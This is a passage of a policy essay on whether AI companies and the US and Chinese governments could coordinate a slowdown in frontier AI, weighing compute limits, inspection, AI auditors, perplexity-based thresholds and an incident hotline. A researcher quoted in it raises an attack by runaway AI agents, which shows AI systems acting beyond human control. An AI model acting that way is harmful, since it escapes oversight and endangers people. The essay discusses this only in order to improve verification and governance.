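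Limits on computing power would shrink the Americans' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step forward in AI takes several times as much computing as the last. If each step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computers would lose only about three-tenths of a step. These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese companies might need the Americans' example less than ChinaTalk thinks. But if the analysis is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without a treaty with China, and a better forecast would have made a very difficult negotiation unnecessary.

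Accurate forecasts could also make cooperation harder, as Critch warned. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If Trump learned that the lead was smaller than he believed, he might want to race. Evidence that it was larger could encourage him to negotiate or convince him that he didn't need to.

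### Disagreements about trust

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This looks like the 20% row of the table, where both companies would be better off if both waited, but a company that waits alone does worse than if it had released. Anthropic fits the same pattern, since it waits 14 days but wants the law to require 60 to 90, though it describes its trial as a first step.

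Inspectors could check whether companies keep their promises, but companies also have secrets to protect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but complains that neither has given them an employee's full access, partly because of intellectual property. An AI auditor that could read everything and report only whether a company had kept its promises would help solve this problem, though the company would still worry about who could tamper with the auditor.

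The companies also need a measure on which to base limits. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and have published OpenAI's own figures. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman also do not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

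The incident channel between Washington and Beijing has the same gaps. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could convince the other that an attack by runaway AI agents was not deliberate. A hotline lets them talk, but the government receiving the call also needs evidence it can check for itself.

For a funder, this dispute makes measurement and inspection that rivals can trust a better investment than AI negotiators. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all published terms without AI help. They lacked a reliable way to know how dangerous the models were and whether everyone else was keeping to the same rules. Measurement and inspection are part of both judgement and coordination tools, so which kind comes first matters less here than what gets built.

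### Disagreements about interests

Better evidence and inspection would not resolve every objection to a slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its leaders now answer to public investors, who may not welcome a longer delay. Companies that are behind may see a slowdown as a way for leading companies to stay ahead. A coordination tool could help the companies that are behind negotiate compensation, perhaps access to safety research or computing power, if they would accept it.

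Trump's position is hard to classify. He has called AI "almost completely good" but has also said "we have to be careful". If he refuses limits on AI because he thinks the danger is small, a serious incident or a convincing test might change his mind. If he mainly dislikes accepting limits from other governments, neither would be enough to make him sign a treaty, and even a good inspection system might look to him like more foreign control. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

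Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and suspects that he would not. His answer would help show whether the obstacle is trust or willingness. If he would support the pause, he and Casar disagree mainly about whether China can be trusted to take part, and better verification could bring them closer. If he would still refuse, he wants the benefits of advanced AI more than the safety of a pause, and verification cannot resolve that disagreement.
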